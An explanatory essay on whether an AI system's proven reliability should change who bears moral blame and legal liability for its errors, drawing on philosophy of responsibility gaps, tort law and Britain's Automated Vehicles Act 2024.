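# Should an AI system's demonstrated reliability change who bears blame for its errors?

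## Blame, liability and reliability

AI systems drive cars, read medical scans, search for legal precedents and run errands online, and they make mistakes at all of these. When a mistake harms someone, moral philosophers and lawyers ask who must answer for it: the person who relied on the system, the company that built it, the organisation that deployed it, or perhaps nobody. People disagree about whether a system's long record of getting a task right should change who answers for the errors it still makes.

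Suppose a man is driving a friend home on a motorway at night, using software that has steered and braked without trouble for two years. While he is looking at his phone, the software fails to detect a lorry stopped in the lane. The car hits it, and the friend breaks an arm. The driver was not watching the road, and the maker sold software that missed the lorry. The passenger did nothing to cause the crash, but she has the medical bills.

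### Blame and two kinds of liability

Whether the driver or the maker must answer for the broken arm depends on what "answer" means. One meaning is moral. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes blame as a response to the judgement that a person is morally responsible for something wrong or bad. Causing harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. A young child can injure someone without being morally responsible, and an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion may cause one without deserving blame.

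Civil liability is a legal duty to pay compensation. It arises mostly under tort law, which provides remedies for wrongful or injurious acts, and the injured person brings the claim. Criminal liability exposes a person to punishment. The state prosecutes, and for most serious offences it must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a guilty act.

Blame and liability don't always go together. If the lane had been empty, the driver would still have looked at his phone, and his passenger could fairly have been angry with him. She could not have sued him for negligence, which requires an injury, though in many countries a prosecutor could have charged him. Liability can also exist without blame. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of an employee who carelessly causes a collision while driving a company car on company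 business. The employer may have to pay even if it did nothing careless itself.

Defendants also do not always pay in proportion to their fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim with a $100,000 injury who bears 1% of the fault, a defendant who bears 98%, and a much richer defendant who bears the last 1%. In some American states, joint and several liability lets the victim collect everything owed from any one defendant at fault, so the richer defendant may have to pay $99,000.

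### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out two conditions that philosophers usually say a person must meet to deserve blame. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom or control. The knowledge condition requires that they were aware of what they were doing and what might follow. Most philosophers keep the two separate, although some treat knowledge as part of control.

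In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger, but if he thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame. That excuse weakens if his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the staff booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers dispute how far back to trace the fault. Some hold that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. Applied step by step, that test excuses many more people than common sense does.

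Both conditions bear on the crash. The driver had a brake pedal, so in one sense he had control, but someone who has let software steer for an hour may need several seconds to take over. After two good years, he also had some reason to think the car would stop. But if the manual in the glovebox warns that the software often misses stationary vehicles at night, his not reading it is comparable to the case of John's booklet. The maker's engineers could not brake for him, but they chose the design and may have known about the flaw. Sometimes nobody meets both conditions, although someone seems to owe the victim an answer. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

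### Negligence, strict liability and defect

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service explains, the injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a competent person in the circumstances. Motorists owe reasonable care, while doctors must meet their profession's prevailing standard. A driver who causes a crash while looking at a phone is clearly negligent. Negligence by a self-driving car's maker is harder to prove, because an injured passenger would have to find a careless decision in the software's development.

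Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Its best-known form applies to defective products. The claimant has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), tort law adopted this rule in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove that manufacturers had been negligent, but tort law has not become fully strict in most other contexts. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than a consumer can.

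So a claim against the maker depends on the meaning of "defect". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. They presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, though the maker may rebut the presumption. A product is not defective merely because a better one becomes available.

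American law has a separate test for design defects. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of case law, treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the test to a Cruise robotaxi that tried to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put. Other companies had documented designs that bring the car to a safe stop after a crash, which is evidence that a safer design was feasible.

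Neither test sets a permitted error rate. Both also assume a recognisable product, and *Acting with AI* (2026) finds that product rules fit cleanly where an AI system works as a bounded tool and less well where it has extended authority to plan. The rules in England and Wales may change. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law there, closes the consultation for its *Product liability* project on 14 January 2027.

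### What a reliability figure is

A reliability figure is an error rate, the number of times a system got a stated task wrong divided by the number of times it tried. Suppose a laboratory drives the car towards a stopped lorry 1,000 times and the software misses the lorry 12 times, an error rate of 1.2%. Another 1,000 runs would probably give a slightly different count, so the figure needs a margin of error. Here the true rate lies between about 0.6% and 2.1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the software missed nothing in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, because a system with that error rate would complete 1,000 runs without a miss about one time in twenty.

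Reliability also depends on conditions. Suppose the laboratory did 900 of its runs by day, with 3 misses, and 100 at night, with 9. The miss rate is 0.3% by day and 9% at night, and the overall rate of 1.2% describes neither. The 9% is the relevant rate for someone driving at night, but it is imprecise, since nine misses in 100 runs fit a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. A system has uneven competence when it is reliable on some tasks but unreliable on others that look similar. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) repeats a saying from the field that for AI the hard things are easy and the easy things are hard.

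The same paper notes that AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is 50% more accurate than the best traditional methods. That comparison is a good reason for a chemist to prefer AlphaFold 3, but it also doesn't show how often the system's predictions will be wrong.

Who measured the reliability also matters. The maker knows the system best, but it has a product to sell, chooses the tests, and can tune the software to them without being dishonest. A hospital or taxi fleet measures in the conditions it cares about, but often on too few cases to catch rare errors. An independent laboratory has less at stake, but it depends on the maker for access and may end up testing last year's version. After a large software update, the old record may in effect describe a different product.

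Demonstrated reliability is a measured record of how often a system errs at a stated task in stated conditions. Verified competence is demonstrated reliability that someone independent of the seller has checked. The driver's two good years are neither, because they are only his memory of one car, and he may have done most of those miles in daylight.

### Three views of who should answer

On the competence view, responsibility for a system's errors should shift as its competence is verified. A driver who looks away from the road while using software that no outsider has tested takes the risk on himself. If an independent body has certified the software to drive on motorways at night with nobody watching the road, looking away is closer to being a passenger on a train. This view extends the knowledge condition, because a verified record is a good reason to trust the system, and people who act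 on good reasons deserve less criticism when things go wrong. Anyone who holds the view has to say how good the record must be and what happens when an error falls just outside the verified task.

On the control view, responsibility belongs to whoever could have directed or stopped the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar usual practice for ordinary machines, in which the operator answers for what the machine does and the manufacturer sometimes answers when it departs from its specification. In the crash, this view points to the driver, who could have braked. But control can also mean the earlier power to shape a design. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often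 less able to spot risks. The committee wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it, and in the case of the missed lorry that may well be the maker.

The ownership view assigns responsibility to whoever makes, deploys or profits from the system, whatever its record. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament took this view in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). They want AI companies to be liable for harm from their models, just as makers of other products are, and one compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in the owner's house. Their centre-right opponents replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is enough.

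According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, a group at Harvard draws a similar conclusion from medieval animal law. The group classifies AI systems as if they were dogs, by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, counts as a small dog with a clear owner, so the city answers for its mistakes. In this scheme, a record of accuracy matters only to the extent that it lowers the danger. The ownership view also needs a rule for dividing liability when the maker and the deployer are different companies.

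### Four directions

Suppose that reliability does move responsibility. There are four places for it to go.

- From the user to the maker. The better the evidence that the software can do the driving, the more reasonable it is for the driver to leave the driving to it, and the more the maker looks like the one who was driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act has a legal category for the body that answers for a self-driving car, and *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that policymakers define similar roles for other autonomous machines.

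- On to a user who ignores a good system. Suppose the software had detected the lorry and begun to brake, and the driver had overridden it. A strong record makes his choice look worse. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, came to a comparable conclusion about professionals in its 2026 statement on English law, which Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises: they may be liable for using AI carelessly, and also for doing without it where a competent person in the same profession would have used it.

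- Away from the maker as well. A maker might point to its record as evidence that it took reasonable care, or that its product was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. If a court agrees, and the driver is not liable either, the passenger pays for her own arm unless insurance or a public scheme covers her. The EU directive has a related defence, which protects a maker if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who find no one to claim against.

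- On to the system itself. No legal system does this at present. In tort law AI systems remain objects that cannot bear legal responsibility, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) puts it. The Law Commission has raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" for discussion, while doubting that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. Ordinary people are less reluctant. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had faulted the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that fault moved to the user or the victim.

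## The autonomous weapon and the responsibility gap

The jurors who learned that an AI system cannot bear fault had to look for somebody else to blame, but in some cases there may be nobody else. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) describes an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The aircraft identified the soldiers correctly, had clear orders, and had reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whether to hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible instead, and he rejects all three.

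### Why Sparrow clears everyone

A careless programmer would be to blame in the ordinary way, so Sparrow assumes a careful one and gives two reasons not to blame that person. The makers may have told the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the people who send it into battle anyway have taken on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, an autonomous machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

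Armed forces prefer to hold the officer who launched the aircraft responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that the officer who launched the aircraft would be responsible in the same way if "autonomous" only meant "unpredictable". But then more autonomous weapons would be less trustworthy, whereas people buy smart weapons because they hit the right target more often. He concludes that autonomy must instead be the capacity to choose targets. The officer's orders influence that choice without determining it, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for it.

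Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that other people would take seriously. An army could lock up or scrap the aircraft, but it is hard to imagine the aircraft suffering as a result. If someone built a machine that could suffer like this, sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, because killing people without such accountability treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who decided and why. Since nobody can properly answer for the aircraft's killings, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons, rather than that they must find a culprit anyway.

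Reliability plays almost no part in Sparrow's reasoning, as his comparison with child soldiers shows. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow's objection is that the child makes decisions the commander doesn't control but is too young to deserve punishment for them. He expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. If he is right, the army would have no one to try for the bombing, even if the weapon had made no errors before that day.

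The example of child soldiers also provides a good reply to him. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, discuss the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They hold that Joseph Kony, who led the group, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give someone a dangerous task they are not competent to perform, and the person who does so is responsible for the result. In the same way, it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. Once she passes a test, she is competent enough to be responsible for her own driving.

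The comparison with a driving test only partly supports the competence view of software. Passing the test shows that other people may reasonably let the learner drive alone, and from then on they can blame her for her own crashes. Software that passes a test can earn the same trust, but nobody can sensibly blame it for its errors, so it cannot take over responsibility from its supervisor as the learner does from her instructor.

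### Machines that go on learning

Sparrow's aircraft does something close to choosing evil, but Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had already reached a similar conclusion from more ordinary machines. He starts from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for what it does unless it departs from its specification. He explains the rule by control, since the operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer.

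Machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias describes office lifts that adapt to traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer used a sound learning method, but the lifts have since changed their own settings to suit the building. Trial and error requires some errors, so the manufacturer can't prevent them all without stopping the learning. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

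Matthias also considers whether a system's record could help answer who is responsible. In a footnote, he says that even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best possible performance, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question. That goes too far, because his own examples show that a record can help us judge the people who build or sell a system, even though it cannot guarantee that the next trip will go well. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of their dangers. He also discusses software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, in places with no experienced pathologist. He clears its programmer because she made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, though this meant more false alarms, and because everyone knew its limitations beforehand. Both judgements depend on how often the system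 errs and in which direction, so no single mistake could settle them.

His argument is also strongest for machines that keep changing after sale, because their records go out of date. A neural network that stays fixed after release may be just as hard to understand from the inside, but a laboratory can test it on a specified task as many times as it likes and count the errors.

### An argument for moving blame to the maker

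Neither Sparrow nor Matthias thinks that a good record moves responsibility to anyone, so people who hold the competence view need an argument of their own. Go back to the driver on the motorway, and suppose that his software did have an independent certificate for driving there at night unwatched. It misses the lorry anyway. The argument might go like this:

1. The certificate gave the driver a good reason to leave the driving to the software.
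2. A person who relies on something for good reasons, and sees no sign that it is failing, has an excuse when it fails.
3. The friend still has a broken arm, and someone must answer for it.
4. The maker vouched for the software, so the maker is to blame.

The first two steps seem right, within limits. A certificate for motorways gives the driver no reason to trust the software on a farm track, and it doesn't excuse him if he saw the car drifting ten minutes earlier. Similar limits apply to a doctor who defers to diagnostic software. But if the driver stayed within these limits, blaming him would mean faulting him for believing the best evidence he had.

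Step 3 is true if it means that the friend deserves an explanation, and perhaps money. It is much less obvious if it means that somebody must have done wrong. Sparrow insists that someone must be able to answer for deaths in war, but he uses this to rule out autonomous weapons, not to decide who is to blame.

Step 4 does not follow from the others, because excusing one person is not a reason to blame another. Suppose a guide takes a group up a mountain because the forecast gives a 1% chance of storms, and a storm injures one of them. The forecast excuses the guide, but that doesn't make the forecaster blameworthy. If storms occur on one in a hundred such days, she did her job well. If she had ignored the radar, she would be to blame for that, whether or not the guide had an excuse.

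The software's maker must likewise be blameworthy for a reason of its own. It might, for example, have tested the software mostly by day and sold it for use at night. It might have known about the trouble with stationary lorries and kept quiet, turned down a cheap repair, or gone on selling after the crash reports began to arrive. Any of these would count against the maker even if the driver had been drunk.

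People probably accept step 4 because it holds for money. The friend's medical bills are a fixed sum, and if the driver doesn't pay them, then the maker, an insurer, the state or the friend will. Blame is not a fixed sum. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes up the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility isn't divided like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, both are fully responsible for the death. By the same reasoning, when one person turns out to have an excuse, nobody else becomes more responsible. People who forget this are likely to blame the nearest human, as in the Post Office Horizon convictions in Britain.

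A maker who vouches for its software by telling drivers that they need not watch the road has taken over that job. It is reasonable to expect the maker to pay if the job goes badly, much as a seller honours a guarantee, though paying isn't an admission of wrongdoing. An honest maker also vouches only for an error rate, and people can read "1 error in 10,000" as an assurance or as a warning. The first reading is a reason to turn to the maker, while the second is a reason to turn to whoever bought the system and used it anyway, which is how Sparrow treats the known limits of a weapon.

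### Errors foreseeable as a rate

If software makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 uses, someone who uses it 200 times has about a 2% chance of ever seeing one. A company that runs it a million times should expect about 100 mistakes and can be almost certain of some, though it can't predict which uses will go wrong.

This foresight doesn't meet the knowledge condition for any particular mistake, since nobody at the company could have known that a particular job would fail. It does meet the condition for the decision to put the software into service, so that decision is what people can sensibly criticise the company for. But they need more than the foresight to justify the criticism, because knowing that a decision will hurt somebody doesn't by itself make it wrong, just as opening a new road isn't wrong merely because people will die on it.

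Simpson and Müller say that an engineered system has a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it ought to be, given what it costs to build, how much harm its failures would do and who would suffer it. Suppose an engineer builds a bridge to the right standard, and rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years brings it down, killing people. On their view, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the resources needed to make the bridge strong enough to survive could do more good elsewhere. An engineer who had put too much sand in the concrete would be responsible.

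One patient's bad reaction to a medicine can't show whether the drug is performing as well as it should. Simpson and Müller use the example of the malaria drug mefloquine. Suppose it should cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000, and a patient called Andy has them. Someone has to count the other patients to know whether the drug meets that standard. Simpson and Müller hold that if it does, nobody is to blame for Andy's hallucinations, although the company that sells the drug knew it could cause harm and may owe him compensation. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the company may deserve blame for doubling the number of hallucinations, but nobody can say whether Andy's are among the extra ones.

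On Simpson and Müller's account, a good record affects blame, but only once someone has decided how good it should be. They set two requirements for military robots. The robots must put civilians at less risk than an army of humans would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. A maker whose robots are safer for civilians than human soldiers, but who could feasibly have halved the remaining errors, fails the second requirement and can be blamed.

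An overall rate can also hide who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11 by cutting the risk to 1 in 19 million for most people while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for a million others. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy, despite its lower death toll, because it makes a million people face five times their old risk for the sake of everyone else.

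Uneven competence can have the same effect. The lorry-detecting software did much worse at night than its overall figure suggested, which would put people who drive at night at greater risk. Ignorance is often a poor excuse for a deployer that has seen only the overall figure, since it could have asked for the breakdown.

Sparrow's aircraft might have a similar problem. Suppose it has flown 10,000 missions without once attacking people it should have spared, but enemy soldiers tried to surrender on only 12 of them. Those 12 cases without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An officer who relied on all 10,000 missions when sending the aircraft to a place where surrenders were likely would be to blame for misreading the evidence. This would be ordinary carelessness, whether or not the aircraft "really" chose its target. In a real army, it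 would probably be more common than the blameless command that Sparrow has in mind.

### Disputes about the gap

Several philosophers deny that there is a gap. According to Da Silva's survey *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Johannes Himmelreich holds that a gap exists only when something with at least minimal agency does the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Himmelreich doubts that cases like Sparrow's meet the second condition, because a proper description of them identifies a person with enough control to be responsible.

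If responsibility depends on control, a better record may have the opposite effect to the one the competence view predicts. A commander has more control over events when he sends a weapon that nearly always does what he expects, so a good record strengthens the case for holding him responsible for what the weapon usually does. The record matters less in the rare cases when the weapon does something unexpected, because his responsibility then depends on the risk he accepted in sending it.

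Daniel Tigard rejects the gap on different grounds. Being responsible can mean deserving blame, but it can also mean owing people one's reasons. Da Silva reports Tigard's suggestion that asking for reasons can deal with some cases in which blame has no proper target. A good record does not change who owes the reasons, but it does give them a reason to offer. They could say, "We released it because it had failed twice in 20,000 trials," although the victim may find that a bad reason. Da Silva adds that an explanation may not be enough when the victim needs redress.

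A responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame, is different from a case in which blame is hard to divide. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. There was plenty of fault, but it was very hard to work out how much belonged to each party. The same difficulty can arise with AI systems that have many developers, testers and operators. In such cases, a good overall record might even do harm if it persuades people that an error was bad luck before anyone has looked for human mistakes.

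John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. Certain choices are tragic, in that someone will suffer a harm that calls for a response whatever the chooser does, as when a doctor has two patients and one ventilator. According to Da Silva, Danaher thinks it is sometimes best to hand these choices to a machine, partly because the machine feels no anguish, even if nobody is then responsible for the outcome. Reliability ought to matter a great deal to his argument, since it would be odd to spare the doctor's feelings by using a machine that chooses badly. But reliability is hard to measure here, because people often disagree about the right answer to a tragic choice, and without an agreed answer errors can't be counted.

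Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, thinks that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. He is arguing against Peter Königs, who accepts that gaps may arise but sees little to worry about, because anyone who was careless or malicious is still to blame. Champagne's definition shows at most that a gap is a problem, not that it is a serious one. He also argues that a robot soldier that tends to pick the correct targets still leaves a gap, because a tendency allows exceptions that nobody intended. He limits this claim to machines with a strict, free-will-like autonomy, which he says nobody has yet built, so it doesn't cover software that brakes to avoid a lorry.

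Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts the value of blame itself. She points to evidence that blaming practices do harm, and argues that AI does not threaten what people should care about, such as reducing wrongdoing. For someone who agrees, a system's reliability record matters as evidence of how much harm the system does, and it hardly matters whether the record excuses anyone.

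Much of this disagreement is older than AI. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to a split over what makes a person responsible. Some philosophers think it depends on facts about the person, such as how much control they had. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think that practices such as resentment and gratitude come first, and that being responsible means being someone it is fitting to treat in these ways. Oimann and Tollon found no writer in the second group who believes in a responsibility gap. On the first view, a record of reliability counts only as evidence about what someone knew or controlled. On the second, the record could help change who is responsible if it led people to stop resenting those who rely on certified machines, and if that leniency was fitting.

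### Answering without being at fault

Champagne and Tonkens proposed in earlier work that a person, such as a senior commander, could fill the responsibility gap by accepting blame in advance for whatever a robot does. Da Silva reports Kiener's objection that a commander who did something wrong is already to blame without volunteering, and one who did nothing wrong can't become blameworthy by volunteering. This objection seems decisive against volunteering for blame, but weaker against volunteering to bear consequences. Champagne now argues that companies will take safety seriously only if they publicly accept real consequences beforehand.

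A good record makes it easier for a company to make that offer. A company that expects about 100 harmful errors a year can set money aside for them, while one that has never measured its errors would be accepting a liability of unknown size. Making the offer is therefore some evidence that a company believes its own figures. If nobody volunteers, the law could require someone to accept liability. Christian List proposes that, if an AI system cannot itself be responsible, someone else should have to accept strict liability for the harm it does, which Da Silva describes as a second-best solution. This would pay the friend's medical bills without anyone having to pretend that the maker was careless, but Da Silva notes that the gap in moral responsibility would remain.

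Kiener himself thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He begins with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used it to describe "agent-regret", a sorrow that includes wishing one's own actions had played no part. A bystander may be just as sad, but has no such wish.

Kiener moves from this feeling to a duty, arguing that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they fully met that obligation. The driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he was taking care. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would wrong them again.

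With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan must answer to the victims, and that in a real accident the testers, designers and regulators might have to answer too. For him, the hard part is dealing with so many answerable people in practice. Victims may get an explanation from each of them and still receive no compensation.

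Being answerable in Kiener's sense does not depend on a record of errors. A driver with forty years of safe driving owes the parents the same answer as a driver who passed his test last week, and agent-regret is equally fitting for both. The same should go for people who build or deploy reliable software. But reliability can change the verdict indirectly, by changing who has a duty to guard against harm. If a regulator, persuaded by the software's verified competence, tells the people in the car that they need not watch the road, they no longer have a duty to watch it and do not have to answer for looking away if the car hits someone. A driver who studies the software's record and decides for himself to stop watching still has that duty.

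## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: a test that moves the driver's liability

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise software to drive a car without anyone watching over it. While that software is driving, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives. This is probably the clearest law built on the competence view, because the driver's liability changes only after the government has checked that the software can do the job. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Most of it is not yet in force, so nobody has used the immunity.

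### The self-driving test

A car passes the self-driving test if it has a feature its makers intended for autonomous travel and can use it to travel autonomously, safely and legally. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), a car travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to step in. It travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low". The test therefore tolerates some errors, but software that needs a person to monitor it fails however rarely it errs, so even an excellent driver-assistance system leaves the liability with the driver.

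The minister authorises individual features, and a car may have several, such as one for motorways and another for car parks. Each authorisation must state the places and circumstances in which the feature passes the test. The department gives the example of a car that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight. That limit would suit the lorry-detecting software, which did much worse at night. The driver would have to take over at dusk and would then bear the ordinary liability again. This is a sensible way to handle uneven competence, provided that the tests are detailed enough to find where the software fails. An examiner who saw only an overall miss rate would have no reason to exclude night driving.

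The Act requires the minister to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The Law Commissions considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that the minister publish a standard, which would reassure the public and give regulators grounds to act when a car fell below it.

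In June 2026 the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put ten draft principles out for consultation. The proposed standard is that of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. This is already above the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low, given what the machines can do. The government answers that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the draft international rules would delay cars that could prevent crashes.

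The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce the data, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The draft principles instead describe how a car should behave. For example, it should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and take care around cyclists. It should also avoid disproportionately raising the risk to any group of road users, which is the worry behind Lenman's example of a policy that saves lives by endangering a minority.

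This makes the test more like a driving test than a reliability record, which weakens the case that it verifies competence. A short series of clean runs leaves the true error rate uncertain. Simulation and road trials can supply many more runs, but the principles don't set a minimum number of runs or a maximum error rate. The government will publish a yearly report on how the cars perform, but drivers will already have immunity by then. The regulator will also rely heavily on information from the companies it regulates.

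### What the driver no longer answers for

While an authorised feature of this kind is switched on, a driver who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, is what section 46 of the Act calls a "user-in-charge". According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on how to put the Act into practice, he need not watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen. But he must have a licence, stay awake and sober, remain in the driving seat and keep off his mobile phone. Section 49 still treats him as the driver for most other purposes, so he must make sure the car is insured and any children are wearing their seat belts.

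Some self-driving features require a person in the driving seat. If that person climbs into the back while the feature is driving, they lose their legal protection and commit a new offence. If the car then kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". If the car speeds or hits a pedestrian while the software is driving, no court can convict him of speeding, careless driving or causing death by dangerous driving. This immunity can continue after he takes the wheel back. If the software hands over a car two seconds from an unavoidable crash, he is still immune, as long as he then drives as a careful and competent driver would.

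The new status comes from the Law Commissions' recommendations. The department justifies the immunity by arguing that the human should not answer for the car's driving once the minister has judged the car able to drive without human monitoring. The immunity is especially important because many traffic offences require no carelessness. A driver who breaks the speed limit is guilty even if he misread the sign in good faith, so without the immunity, someone in the driving seat who was effectively a passenger would be guilty when the software exceeded the limit.

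The immunity has no exception for a user who sees the danger. Suppose the man on the motorway sees the lorry, realises the car isn't slowing down and does nothing. On the wording of the Act he commits no driving offence, though his friend with the broken arm would be right to be furious with him. There is a case for this rule, because a duty to react to visible danger could easily become a duty to look out for it, and software that needs someone to keep watch doesn't pass the test.

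Section 48 sets out when the immunity does not apply. A user who gets out and leaves the car illegally parked is liable for the parking, and one whose car enters a toll road without paying is liable for the toll. A user also loses immunity if he tampers with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised places and circumstances, or knows that someone else has. The tampering has to be deliberate. If a fault lets the motorway feature switch itself on in a country lane, the user seems to keep his immunity, because nobody interfered with the car. Under the draft principles, the car should recognise its own limits, so the user need not know exactly what the software can handle.

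Under section 51, a user keeps his immunity if he relies on an authorisation that the government has changed, suspended or withdrawn and could not reasonably be expected to know about the change. His immunity therefore depends on whether he had good reason to trust the software, even if the government has since decided that nobody should. The section writes the knowledge condition for blame into criminal law. To keep such cases rare, the department suggests that companies might switch off a suspended feature remotely.

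### A crash after the handover

The remaining exception concerns the handover from the software to the driver. Suppose the driver and his friend are on the motorway again, with an authorised feature driving. The software issues a "transition demand" because the rain is too heavy for it to handle. This demand gives the driver a limited time to take over. The Act does not fix the time, but United Nations rules on automated lane-keeping require at least 10 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 310 metres.

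Suppose a driver is watching a film on a self-driving car's built-in screen when an alarm sounds and the film cuts out, giving him ten seconds to take over. During that time, the software must keep driving safely and legally. If the car hits something in the sixth second, the driver is still immune from prosecution for how it was driven. At the end of the ten seconds, the car must signal that his time is up, and he loses that immunity. If he still hasn't taken over and the car hits a stopped lorry in the fourteenth second, prosecutors can charge him with careless driving.

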